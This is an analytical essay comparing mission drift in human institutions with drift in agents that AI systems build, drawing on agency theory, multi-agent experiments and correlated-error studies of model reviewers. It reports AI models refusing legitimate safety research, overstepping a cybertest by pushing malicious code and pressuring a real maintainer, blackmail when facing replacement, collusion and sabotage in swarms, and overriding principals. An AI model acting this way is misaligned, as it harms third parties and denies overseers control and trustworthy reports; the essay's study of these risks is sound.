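# Human-founded institutions and AI-built agents: where the comparison fails and what each difference does to drift

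## Why an AI might build an agent, and how that resembles founding an institution

People often set up an organization when they want something done for longer than they can do it themselves. A shopkeeper forms a company, or a donor endows a charity. The organization gets money, staff and a written purpose, and it keeps making decisions after the founder has retired or died. Many organizations end up doing something other than what the founder intended.

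AI systems have begun to do something that looks like founding an institution. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and chooses those steps itself. Such agents can start other agents, give them instructions and leave them to work. An AI system with a long task, even a harmless one, may conclude that its best plan includes setting up an agent to continue the task. The agent's relationship to the AI would be roughly that of a charity to its founder, and one might expect it to drift from its purpose as charities do.

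A founder here is the person who sets up an institution, or the AI system that builds an agent, to serve a purpose. An institution is a lasting organization staffed by people, such as a firm, a foundation or a government agency. An AI-built agent is a system, built by another AI system, that pursues a task over time and makes its own decisions. Drift occurs when what either one does gradually departs from the purpose its founder gave it.

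### From a plan to an agent

Suppose the goal is to keep a rural district's wells safe to drink from for thirty years. One plan is to write a fixed list of rules: which wells to test, in which months, with which kit, and what reading should close a well. The list will work until a new pollutant appears or the kit's maker goes out of business. Another plan is to set up something that can read the results as they come in and decide how to respond. A person might found a charity to do this, while an AI system could start an agent, which would probably be much cheaper.

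Stuart Armstrong made the general point in a short post, *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey. Armstrong was writing about "tool AI", a system that only recommends plans and leaves the acting to people. The argument runs as follows (step 4 is implicit in Armstrong's version):

1. The AI has to find the best plan for some goal, and the plan must stay within the resources of whoever controls the AI: energy, money, social power and so on.
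2. The best plans use those resources most effectively.
3. One of the resources is the AI itself, which is unusually good at working out what to do.
4. A fixed list of steps draws on that ability once, while the AI is writing the list. An agent draws on it again every time events depart from the forecast.
5. So for almost any goal the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better this plan is.

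Armstrong notes that the plan could instead be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that copies the AI's software into an agent design. It could even just lead people to keep consulting the AI and following its advice.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* turns a similar argument into a story. The language model in it has no goals of its own and no memory between queries. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model names two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model writes a short script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code it gets back. That script is a small agent, with a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote it because training had shaped the model to give good answers, and a program that calls language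 models is a good answer that is easy to come up with.

In the story, the user reads the script and does not run it. The piece then describes what would have happened if the user had run it, with a swarm of programs learning to coordinate, and ends by claiming that all models will eventually kill people through agents. Fiction cannot support that claim, and the comparison with institutions does not depend on it. The story is useful for its mechanism, in which a system with no wish to found anything produces an agent.

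One reader of Armstrong's post objected that a tool AI ordered to do some finite thing "and stop" would be disobeying if it created an agent that carried on. The reply was that the order only requires the planner itself to stop, so it could still suggest a plan that includes an agent that keeps going. The objection has some force for finite tasks. If the goal is a million paperclips, an agent that halts at a million will do, and so might a list of steps. The wells differ because the goal itself runs for thirty years. Other readers complained that nobody had specified the system, and a defender of the argument conceded that it held for certain only in a toy set-up and that finding out how far it generalized would be "a much longer project".

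Engineers have built systems in which agents direct other agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check step by step. All of them ran on an early version of one model from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas from an earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route, and told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine without internet access, and used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. The job took 28.7 hours. No researcher steered it, though the harness (the ordinary program around a language model that gives it instructions, tools and memory) sent the lead 19 automatic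 reminders of the time remaining.

This is founding only in a weak sense, even though few human managers ever direct 999 subordinates. The researchers created the helpers and fixed the hierarchy, and the team had nothing left to do once the proof was finished. Commercial tools follow the same pattern. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's coding product that, once the user switches it on, lets a lead agent delegate to several teammates. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026), a software vendor's summary of work at Anthropic, describes a somewhat closer case. A research version of Claude working on the Riemann hypothesis coordinated 60 subagents, and the system sorted itself into idea generators, validators and paper writers. A vendor's summary is thin evidence, but if it is accurate, the division of labor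 came from the AI.

None of these agents was given a task lasting anything like thirty years. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points to one obstacle. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but they struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. An agent that looks after wells for decades would be such a peer. So the practice so far looks more like subcontracting than endowing a foundation, though it is changing fast. The previous Fermat proof, only months earlier, took dozens of agents eleven days on a platform made for formalizing mathematics. Anthropic's report on that run describes people occasionally commenting on priorities or offering encouragement, while the later team received neither.

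### Four things an AI might build

The word "agent" covers several rather different constructions, and a founder's purpose sits in a different place in each.

The kind of agent that takes the fewest resources to build is a prompted copy: another instance of an existing model, run in a harness and given a text that describes its job. Setting one up doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a neural network behaves. The Fermat agents were all prompted copies, and the lead differed from a helper only in its text and its place in the hierarchy.

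An AI could also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on chosen examples. This moves some of the agent's purpose from the prompt into the weights, where it is harder to read but also harder to lose by accident when somebody shortens the prompt. Training a new model from scratch gives the founder the most control over the agent's character, at least in principle. But the new model inherits nothing from existing models, including any good habits their developers trained into them, and training it probably requires more computing power than most AI systems could obtain alone.

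Finally, the AI might write ordinary code with no model inside. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. For $20,000 in usage fees, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. A compiler makes only the decisions written into its code, so it is an agent only in a very weak sense. The paperclip script is a mixture, with a few lines of ordinary code that call a model for every real decision.

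Martin's helpers and Osmani's teammates are prompted copies. Most of what people can currently observe about AI-built agents therefore probably concerns prompted copies, and may not apply to a model that another AI has trained.

### The case for the comparison

One reader of Armstrong's post had guessed from the title that it would be about a broader pattern, in which things people make for a purpose, including governments and businesses as well as computer programs, develop features that both serve and hinder that purpose. This is roughly the comparison between building an agent and founding an institution. A founder with a purpose and limited attention sets up something that can make decisions, gives it resources and a statement of purpose that cannot cover every case, and turns to other things. It then acts on its own interpretation of the purpose, in circumstances the founder did not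 expect and under pressures the founder does not feel. This description applies whether or not the staff are human, so if these conditions are what makes institutions drift, AI-built agents should drift too.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) goes further, arguing in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations already are artificial intelligent agents. A leading AI textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and Kuipers finds that corporations qualify. They have goals, plans and resources to act with. Their knowledge is partly in databases and memos, but mostly in the minds of their members. They draw inferences through business procedures and through members who check one person's decision against the corporation's priorities before anyone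 acts on it. They have no fixed lifespan. A tiny corporation is hardly distinguishable from its creators, but a large one is an agent in its own right. As proof, Kuipers points out that Apple could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

The Apple case is ambiguous evidence about drift. Kuipers regards a corporation's internal checks as a fairly good way of stopping any powerful individual, including the founder, from changing its priorities. If that is right, a founder can lose control of an institution that is still holding to its purpose, and sometimes it is the founder who has departed from that purpose. In Kuipers's account, the pressure on corporations to depart from their purpose comes from a kind of natural selection, in which the survivors are those that accumulate and protect wealth, whatever their founders set them up to do. Kuipers adds that a robot may or may not have a survival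 drive, because people design it.

There is also a gap in the logic. Kuipers puts corporations into the class of artificial agents. The founding comparison needs the other members of the class to share the corporations' habits, and that does not follow. (Bats are mammals, which says nothing about how whales get around.)

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) compare for-profit firms with systems of language-model agents so that engineers can borrow from the science of organizations. They find a counterpart for most features of a firm. Management sets a firm's goals, while a user or provider sets those of an agent system. Contracts help to shape incentives in a firm, as a reward function does in an agent system. They still conclude that the two are fundamentally different, partly because language models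 lack bodies and genuine human experience. Their comparison doesn't include an AI system that sets the goals. When an AI builds the agent, there is one more step between what people wanted and what the agent does.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the fullest list of differences in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He compares corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical superintelligence that cares only about the number of paperclips and is much more extreme than an agent that looks after wells. Much of the list is about power. The maximizer can scale up one big brain, while a company has to get many small ones to talk to each other. It may invent tactics that no human has imagined, overcome a shortage of material resources, or pull far ahead of its rivals. One entry is about the maximizer's motive, which really would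 lead it to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips. These differences affect how much damage a wrong purpose can do, and a big enough lead would leave nobody able to correct it. They have little to do with whether a sound purpose goes wrong over time.

The differences that do bear on drift are more mundane:

- A corporation consists of people, who do not always pull in the same direction and who might balk at some orders. Economists study the first half of this under the name of agency costs.
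- The maximizer can add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. A company has to hire.
- The maximizer can think and act faster than people or corporations can react.
- Legal and public pressure falls on a corporation's managers personally, whatever happens to its earnings.
- A corporation lives among rivals, governments and trading partners that run at the same speed and are at least as clever.
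- The maximizer can rewrite its own algorithms at a low level, where a corporation is stuck with human brains. Yudkowsky counts this as a source of power, but an agent that rewrites itself could also alter its purpose along the way.

It is unclear whether each of these differences increases or reduces drift. Staff with conflicting aims can pull an institution away from its purpose, but they can also refuse to go along when someone else tries to do so. Perfect cooperation among copies is a conjecture about superintelligence, and today's systems fall well short of it. Anthropic's experiments with swarms of Claude agents found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage, and Martin reports that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The list also omits the difference between a charter, which people interpret, and a prompt or a program.

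Yudkowsky warns against settling such questions by label, with slogans such as "superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations" or "corporations are the real danger". The same warning applies to the claim that AI-built agents will drift because they are a sort of institution. Whether they will depends on which causes of drift in human institutions also affect AI-built agents.

### What counts as drift

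Management scholars have a literature on "mission drift", much of it about microfinance. Lenders that had set out to make small loans to the poor moved towards larger loans and wealthier clients, and Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus publicly accused several of them of drifting. In 2019, *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, extended the idea to organizations of every kind. It defines mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders see as central and distinctive about the organization.

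In their theory, organizations face conflicting and changing values from customers, regulators, professions and their own members. The conflict scatters people's attention, and the organization starts to act out of character. These departures tend to be coordinated when leaders follow the pressures closely. Otherwise, small decisions can pile up, as in one church whose minor choices amplified one another until it had radically departed from its old ways. Spare resources have a U-shaped effect. Organizations with very little bend their core business to suit their funders, those with a great deal indulge in pet projects, and those in between mostly make peripheral changes.

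Grimes and colleagues do not think drift is always bad. Outsiders judge it by whether the organization still seems authentic, and separately by whether it is responding to a changing world. Netflix successfully disrupted its business of distributing other companies' films by producing its own. Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, stuck to its existing model and started renting DVDs online only in 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

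Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that the theory of mission drift assumes a single clear mission that everyone important accepts, when almost all organizations have several objectives. Some organizations keep their missions in separate units, so one audience may see drift where another sees business as usual. Others try to integrate their missions, which leaves no clear point of reference for judging drift. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that puts more money into research may be drifting away from its commercial mission or investing in it. Conflicting values that could pull an organization with one mission off course could also help one with several missions stay on course, because every goal has somebody to defend it.

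They also object to how the theory uses the word "drift." Earlier authors used it for a slow, unintended process that people often recognize only in retrospect, and the critics say a theory that includes deliberate, well-managed change confuses drift with strategy. Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied in *Beyond hybridity* that their article had already dealt with the main criticism, about single missions. The critics seem to have the better case on the word's meaning, because if every deliberate change counts as drift, asking how often institutions drift is the same as asking how often they change.

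The founder's purpose is a better standard than public image for measuring drift when comparing institutions with AI-built agents. An agent that an AI set up to look after wells may have no public, but its founder did give it a purpose. Drift measured this way is easy to confuse with two similar things.

Misspecification happens when the founder writes the purpose down wrongly at the start, so that faithful obedience gives the wrong result. Suppose the instruction is "keep the number of wells reported unsafe as low as possible". An agent that tests as few wells as it can is following the instruction, so it hasn't drifted, even if the trouble takes years to show. The swarm in the paperclip story is also misspecified, since it faithfully pursues the goal in the script. One branch even saves the programs it shuts down so it can check later that it is preserving their intent. With drift, the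 instructions are sound and the agent tests every well for the first few years. Then it starts to skip the remote ones, which cost more to reach, and eventually it tests only the wells along the road.

Sensible adaptation can also be confused with drift. If a new pollutant appears and the agent switches to a kit that can detect it, the agent has changed its conduct while keeping its purpose. A reasonable test is whether the founder would approve knowing the facts, though people can disagree about that for years. When many microfinance lenders became for-profit companies, Yunus considered it a betrayal. Their defenders replied that only outside capital would let them reach large numbers of poor people, and Varendh-Mansson and colleagues report that the criticism receded.

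Their point about multiple missions also applies to AI-built agents. The agent in charge of the wells also has to stay within a budget, obey the law and accept correction. It could drift without dropping any of these goals, by giving the budget a little more weight each year. An observer who checked the goals one at a time might well miss the drift.

### Onset and correction

Any difference between institutions and AI-built agents can affect drift in two ways. It can change how often drift begins, which is a matter of onset, and it can change how often somebody notices the drift and undoes it, which is a matter of correction. The two need not move together, and a little arithmetic shows why it is unsafe to look at onset alone. Let *U* be the average time an institution or agent stays on purpose before drift begins, and *D* the average time from then until someone puts it right. Over the long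 run the share of time it spends off purpose is

$$\frac{D}{U+D}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that an institution stays on purpose for ten years at a stretch and takes one year to recover from each lapse. It is off purpose for 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. An agent that stays on purpose for a hundred years at a stretch, but whose lapses last twenty years because nobody is looking, is off purpose for 20/120 of the time, or about 17%, even though it starts to drift far less often. Nobody has measured how often an AI-built agent that runs for years lapses, or how long its lapses last. If nobody ever corrects the agent, a single lapse puts it off purpose permanently.

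## Staff with values of their own, and agents that share one model

An institution's staff often lead it away from its purpose, but they are also often the ones who notice and object. An AI that builds an agent can do without people, but it then loses their good influence along with the bad. At present, it usually replaces them with copies of one model.

### How staff cause drift

Staff want things for themselves, and nobody can watch them all the time. Economists call the person who acts the agent and the person they act for the principal. This sense of "agent" is much older than the one in AI and includes estate agents and cabinet ministers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate the relation with a gold mine whose owner can see the gold but not the miner's effort. A good result brings the owner $2,000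 and a bad one $500. The chance of a good result is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner slacks. On a flat wage the miner slacks, since hard work is tiring and pays nothing extra, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good result gets the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected return to about $1,433 after the bonus.

The bonus has to be surprisingly large. If hard work costs the miner *c* and the bonus is *b*, the miner will work hard only if

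$$\tfrac{2}{3}b - c \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b \ge 3c.$$

So $100 is just enough when the miner values the effort at about $33. The owner then pays $67 on average for $33 worth of effort. The other $33 is an agency rent, which the miner earns only because the owner cannot see the work underground. Agency costs are everything a principal loses in this way, including rents, the expense of checking, and work left undone.

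An institution can tolerate the same amount of slacking for a century and still serve its purpose, so a steady agency cost is not yet drift. Drift starts when the slacking that goes unnoticed grows. For example, someone who tests wells for a charity might skip one remote well, hear nothing about it, and skip five the next year.

Staff can also cause drift without being selfish. Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* starts from Max Weber's picture of a bureaucracy, in which trained, salaried experts apply general rules so that nobody has to issue instructions for each case. This works only if officials follow the rules reliably, so the organization rewards them for it with promotions, raises and pensions. After enough years, many officials value the rules for their own sake, which Merton called the displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the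 Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor ruled that Balchen could not become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his required five years of continuous residence in the United States, even though it was an American expedition and he had been on a ship that flew the American flag.

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied the leaders of Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, who were supposed to be against rule by the few. Thousands of members cannot run a party's daily business, so they elect officials. The officials learn skills that the members lack, and they control the party's newspapers and funds. Most members are content to let them run the party. An official who used to be a manual worker now has a salary and some standing, and doesn't want to go back to the factory. Gradually,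 the officials come to care more about preserving the organization and their own positions than about the risky things the party was founded to do. Michels called this an iron law, which was too strong. Lipset, Trow and Coleman's *Union Democracy* (1956) describes a counterexample, an American printers' union in which two parties had competed for office for decades.

In other cases the ordinary members keep an organization going after its work is finished. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, known for its March of Dimes fund-raising campaign, in 1938 to fight polio. Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, so the charity should have begun to wind down. But in *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills found that many of its volunteers had become attached to the organization itself and expected it to find another cause. In 1958 it took up birth defects.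 It is hard to say whether this was drift. The new cause was a good one and the old one had largely gone away, but Roosevelt had died in 1945, so nobody could ask him whether he approved of the change.

Some of these mechanisms have no obvious counterpart in an AI-built agent. A prompted copy of a model has no pension and doesn't get tired. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had no volunteers to disappoint, and they stopped when the proof was done. Michels's mechanism might apply in part, since an agent that had looked after wells for ten years would know a great deal that nobody else knew. But the agent would also need a reason to want to stay in charge.

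Merton's mechanism looks the most likely to carry over to AI agents. It requires only that someone repeatedly reward a learner for a kind of conduct until the conduct no longer depends on its original purpose. Training a model is quite like that. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it may come to treat finishing them as an end in itself, and some of the evidence from 2026 suggests that this happens.

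### How the same people restrain it

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organization can leave or complain. They can also refuse an order or talk to a journalist. In the 1990s Jeffrey Wigand told the public what the tobacco company Brown & Williamson knew about nicotine, which he knew only because he had been its head of research.

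Arbital points out that even a tobacco company's staff might refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them too. A board of directors could perhaps end up in a position where it would approve such a plan, but most firms do not act against the personal interests of every director, employee and shareholder at once. There are also limits to what staff will do to keep a firm alive. This limits how badly an institution can behave, because it has to work through people who live in the same world as everyone else.

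The restraint also comes from outside the institution. A water tester learned from parents, school or a profession not to falsify safety records, long before joining the charity. If the charity's managers slowly come to accept falsifying records, the tester's view doesn't automatically change with theirs. Other testers were taught different things, so some will object early and some never will. A manager who wants everyone to cooperate has to overcome the objections of the most stubborn tester.

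We should not overstate this. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because a man in a lab coat told them to. It took decades for anyone like Wigand to come forward. A principal can also choose staff who won't object. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals picked agents to decide how much money to give away. It reports that the principals tended to pick the agents who would give least, and that donations fell.

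Replacing a whole staff with compliant people takes years, and the people who leave may talk about why. Someone who wants more compliant AI agents can change a paragraph in the prompt or switch to another model in an afternoon.

### What agency theory predicts

Agency theory deals with delegation to people who have interests of their own, so it might also help when the agents are machines. The economist Robin Hanson and some researchers on AI risk have argued about how much it helps.

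The argument began with a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his scenario, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as profits or fewer complaints to the police, but helps less with the goals people actually have, which are harder to measure. Over time, society gets very good at pursuing the measurable goals and loses its ability to pursue the others. Meanwhile, systems that seek influence tend to acquire it, and eventually they might be able to take over. The part about measurable goals is closer to misspecification than to drift, and the part about influence is about agents with aims of their own.

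Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the catastrophe Christiano describes would be a very strange kind of agency problem. If AI doubles the value of what people get done, Hanson would expect their losses to agents to roughly double too, which leaves people better off. Christiano's story ends in catastrophe only if the losses outgrow the gains, and Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. In economists' models, agents typically reason perfectly and still earn only modest rents. Hanson also thinks it far from obvious that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom would do worse by choosing cleverer ones.

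(There was a twelve-year-old king of England in 1483, Edward V. His uncle Richard, a capable man who was supposed to protect him, had himself crowned instead, and Edward was never seen again. One case doesn't settle the question, but it does show what the example leaves out. Nobody was in a position to make Richard keep to the terms of his job.)

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the economic literature provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them he did not think the scenario needed unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would be enough if AI systems saved them and later used them to gain influence. A bodyguard on normal wages can still buy a gun and shoot the employer, and an economist would not count the shooting as a rent.

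They also found that the models seldom cover an agent that reasons better than its principal. After a long search, and conversations with several specialists in contract theory, they could find only two papers that do. Nearly all the models assume the principal knows everything the agent might do, which rules out an agent that thinks of something nobody had considered. The models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. A small change in their assumptions about effort or information can change the best contract completely.

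Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory. He put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. Hanson seems right that nobody has shown that cleverness alone makes agents worse. But Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument on the main point. If economists have hardly ever modeled a principal who is outmatched, the absence of disasters from their models is very weak evidence.

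The gap in understanding matters less between an AI founder and the agent it builds. If the agent is a copy of the founder, they are equally clever, and the founder knows fairly well what the agent could think of. The people who gave the founder its task are the principals who are outmatched.

Hanson also lists conditions that, according to the literature, make agency problems worse, and two of them apply to copies of one model. Agents are harder to manage when they are unique, because the principal cannot easily replace them. Copies are interchangeable, so on this count they should earn very little rent. But agents are also harder to manage when they can easily coordinate with each other, and copies ought to be good at that. A human manager who wants to hide something from the owner has to worry that the bookkeeper will reveal it, and this may be less of a worry when both are copies of the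 same model.

Rauba and colleagues have since applied the theory to AI systems that direct other AI systems. They argue that a principal-agent problem requires private information and conflicting goals, and that such systems have both.

There is a strong case that helpers have private information. Each helper reads its own documents and gets its own results, and the lead sees a report. The lead cannot determine a helper's purpose from its weights, and may not see its reasoning either. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the lead read everything that every helper reads, its own context window would overflow and delegating would be pointless. The lead in the Fermat run could not have followed all its helpers closely.

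The case for conflicting goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on tests in which some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets in a simulated company when they faced replacement or could not otherwise reach their goals. Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson had reported a milder conflict in 2023, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. These are conflicts between models and people. Rauba and colleagues mostly leave for the future the question of whether a model will come into conflict with another model that delegates to it.

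Researchers on AI risk distinguish an agent that secretly works against its principal now from one that behaves well until it has won enough trust to do as it likes. Economists have long called the first moral hazard and the second adverse selection, and the translation is useful because they have remedies for each, such as closer monitoring, bonuses, screening and reputation. But the owner of the gold mine could solve the problem because the miner wanted money, and nobody knows what reward would work the same way for a copy of a language model. Rauba and colleagues answer that it makes sense to treat these models as maximizers because developers train them to optimize an objective, but a trained model won't necessarily work harder for a bonus.

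### A company of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that copying AI agents would eliminate a firm's principal-agent problem, in which employees work for something other than the company's profits. Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The firm could then run much more like the product of a single mind. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

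Staffing an institution with copies of one model removes the differences among the staff, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the staff and the founder. Suppose the model that looks after the wells has the right purpose except that it gives a little too much weight to tidy reports. A thousand copies will all have that flaw. A thousand human employees would have many different failings, some of which would partly cancel out. An employee who didn't care about tidiness might also ask why the untidy wells had disappeared from the reports.

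So Patel's claim holds only if the copied model has the founder's purpose. An AI founder that copies itself nearly meets this condition, at least at the start, but the copies may well not share the purpose of the people behind the founder. Patel concedes something like this in a footnote, where he expects a worse agency problem between AI managers who know everything and shareholders who know roughly nothing.

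Copies of one model may not always agree with each other, because some aims refer to whoever has them. If every copy wants to finish *its own* task, two copies with identical weights want different things, just as two people who both want to win the same race do. A copy prompted to keep spending down will get in the way of one prompted to test more wells. The collusion and sabotage that Anthropic found in its swarms all occurred among agents of one model family. A firm of copies might still have much lower agency costs than a firm of people, which would remove one common cause of drift but not all of them.

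### Whether models refuse

If AI-built agents lack some of the vices of human staff, it matters whether they also lack the habit of refusing. The best direct comparison is *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on cheating.

Most of the experiments used a die. Participants saw ten rolls, reported them, and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report of the rolls used paid 35 cents, and falsely reporting ten sixes paid 60. In the comparison of people with models, 390 participants wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls. Another 975 people received these instructions and did the reporting, and they were paid for following the instructions. Language models also received them.

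Nearly all people and models complied when the instructions asked for honesty, but the models obeyed far more often when the instructions asked for full cheating. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across both games, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. The wording does not explain the difference, because models still obeyed the instructions that participants had written for people, and many people still refused those written for machines.

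Warnings helped somewhat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on most of the models. A flat prohibition on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. This is a problem for a founder who wants restraint in unforeseen cases, because such a prohibition only covers cases someone has foreseen.

A manager may also hesitate to ask staff for something wrong because the request has to be explicit. Köbis and colleagues found that this hesitation depends on how the instructions are given. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 75% were. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the cheating without asking for it, honesty fell to about 15%. When participants gave instructions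 in plain language in the die game, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people. In the tax game, they asked machines only slightly more often.

These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old models, so the exact rates probably no longer hold. They also measure obedience, which is only one part of drift. But obedience is important when the top of an organization has drifted. Suppose a departure needs the cooperation of three subordinates who decide independently. If each goes along with probability 0.4, all three do so about 6% of the time, compared with about 86% if the probability is 0.95.

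More recent models do sometimes refuse, including when refusal is unwanted. When testers had them work as coding assistants in an AI lab, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research because of concerns about where the research was going. A founder who wants agents with scruples will have to accept some misplaced refusals, as employers of people do.

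An incident in July 2026 is more worrying, because no one told the model to do anything wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models can break into computer systems. The target was a simulated network, but the models also had access to the real internet, and the testers had turned off the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. None of the agents raised the alarm, which came from the institute's human security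 team after it noticed unusual data transfers.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation with seven models. They let each model continue the task, and separately asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone. Six of the seven often went ahead in circumstances where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 carried on even after the researchers added 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

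Mythos 5 gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task. The model seems to closely resemble Merton's official, with task completion in place of the rulebook. The researchers say their evidence about causes is indirect, because they did not have details of how the models were trained.

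In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32%. Anthropic's later models tried this in 1% of cases or fewer. The later models may have better values, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

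A human tester who knew that something would hurt a stranger might also do it and find excuses. But the tester would usually have had to persuade colleagues, some of whom would have been less sympathetic to those excuses.

### Ten reviewers who share a blind spot

A founder could try to replace the missing colleagues by having some copies check the work of others. How well this works depends on whether the copies overlook the same problems.

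Suppose ten reviewers look at the agent's conduct, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a given departure. If they notice independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one catches it about 97% of the time. If they are copies that always succeed or fail together, they catch it 30% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Real reviewers are somewhere in between. One simple way to fill in the middle is to suppose that a share *h* of departures falls into a blind spot that no copy can see into, and that the copies are independent on the rest. To keep each reviewer's overall rate at 0.3, the chance of noticing a visible departure has to be 0.3/(1 − *h*). Ten reviewers then catch a departure with probability

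$$(1-h)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{0.3}{1-h}\right)^{10}\right].$$

| Share of departures in the blind spot | Caught by one copy | Caught by ten | Caught by a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 30% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If all copies of a model share a blind spot covering 50% of problems, ten copies already catch nearly all of the other half, and paying for ninety more adds almost nothing. Adding one reviewer of a different kind, with the same 30% chance of noticing a problem but without the blind spot, would raise the total caught from 50% to 65%.

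People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult. Ten employees who trained together and fear the same boss may be only as good a check as three or four independent ones. A fair comparison should therefore assume that staff share some blind spots and that agents running on one model share more.

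Different AI models seem to make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Both papers studied mostly test questions, and nobody seems to have measured how often models jointly overlook an agent that is slowly changing what it does. Still,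 a reviewer model from a rival company may be less independent than one would hope.

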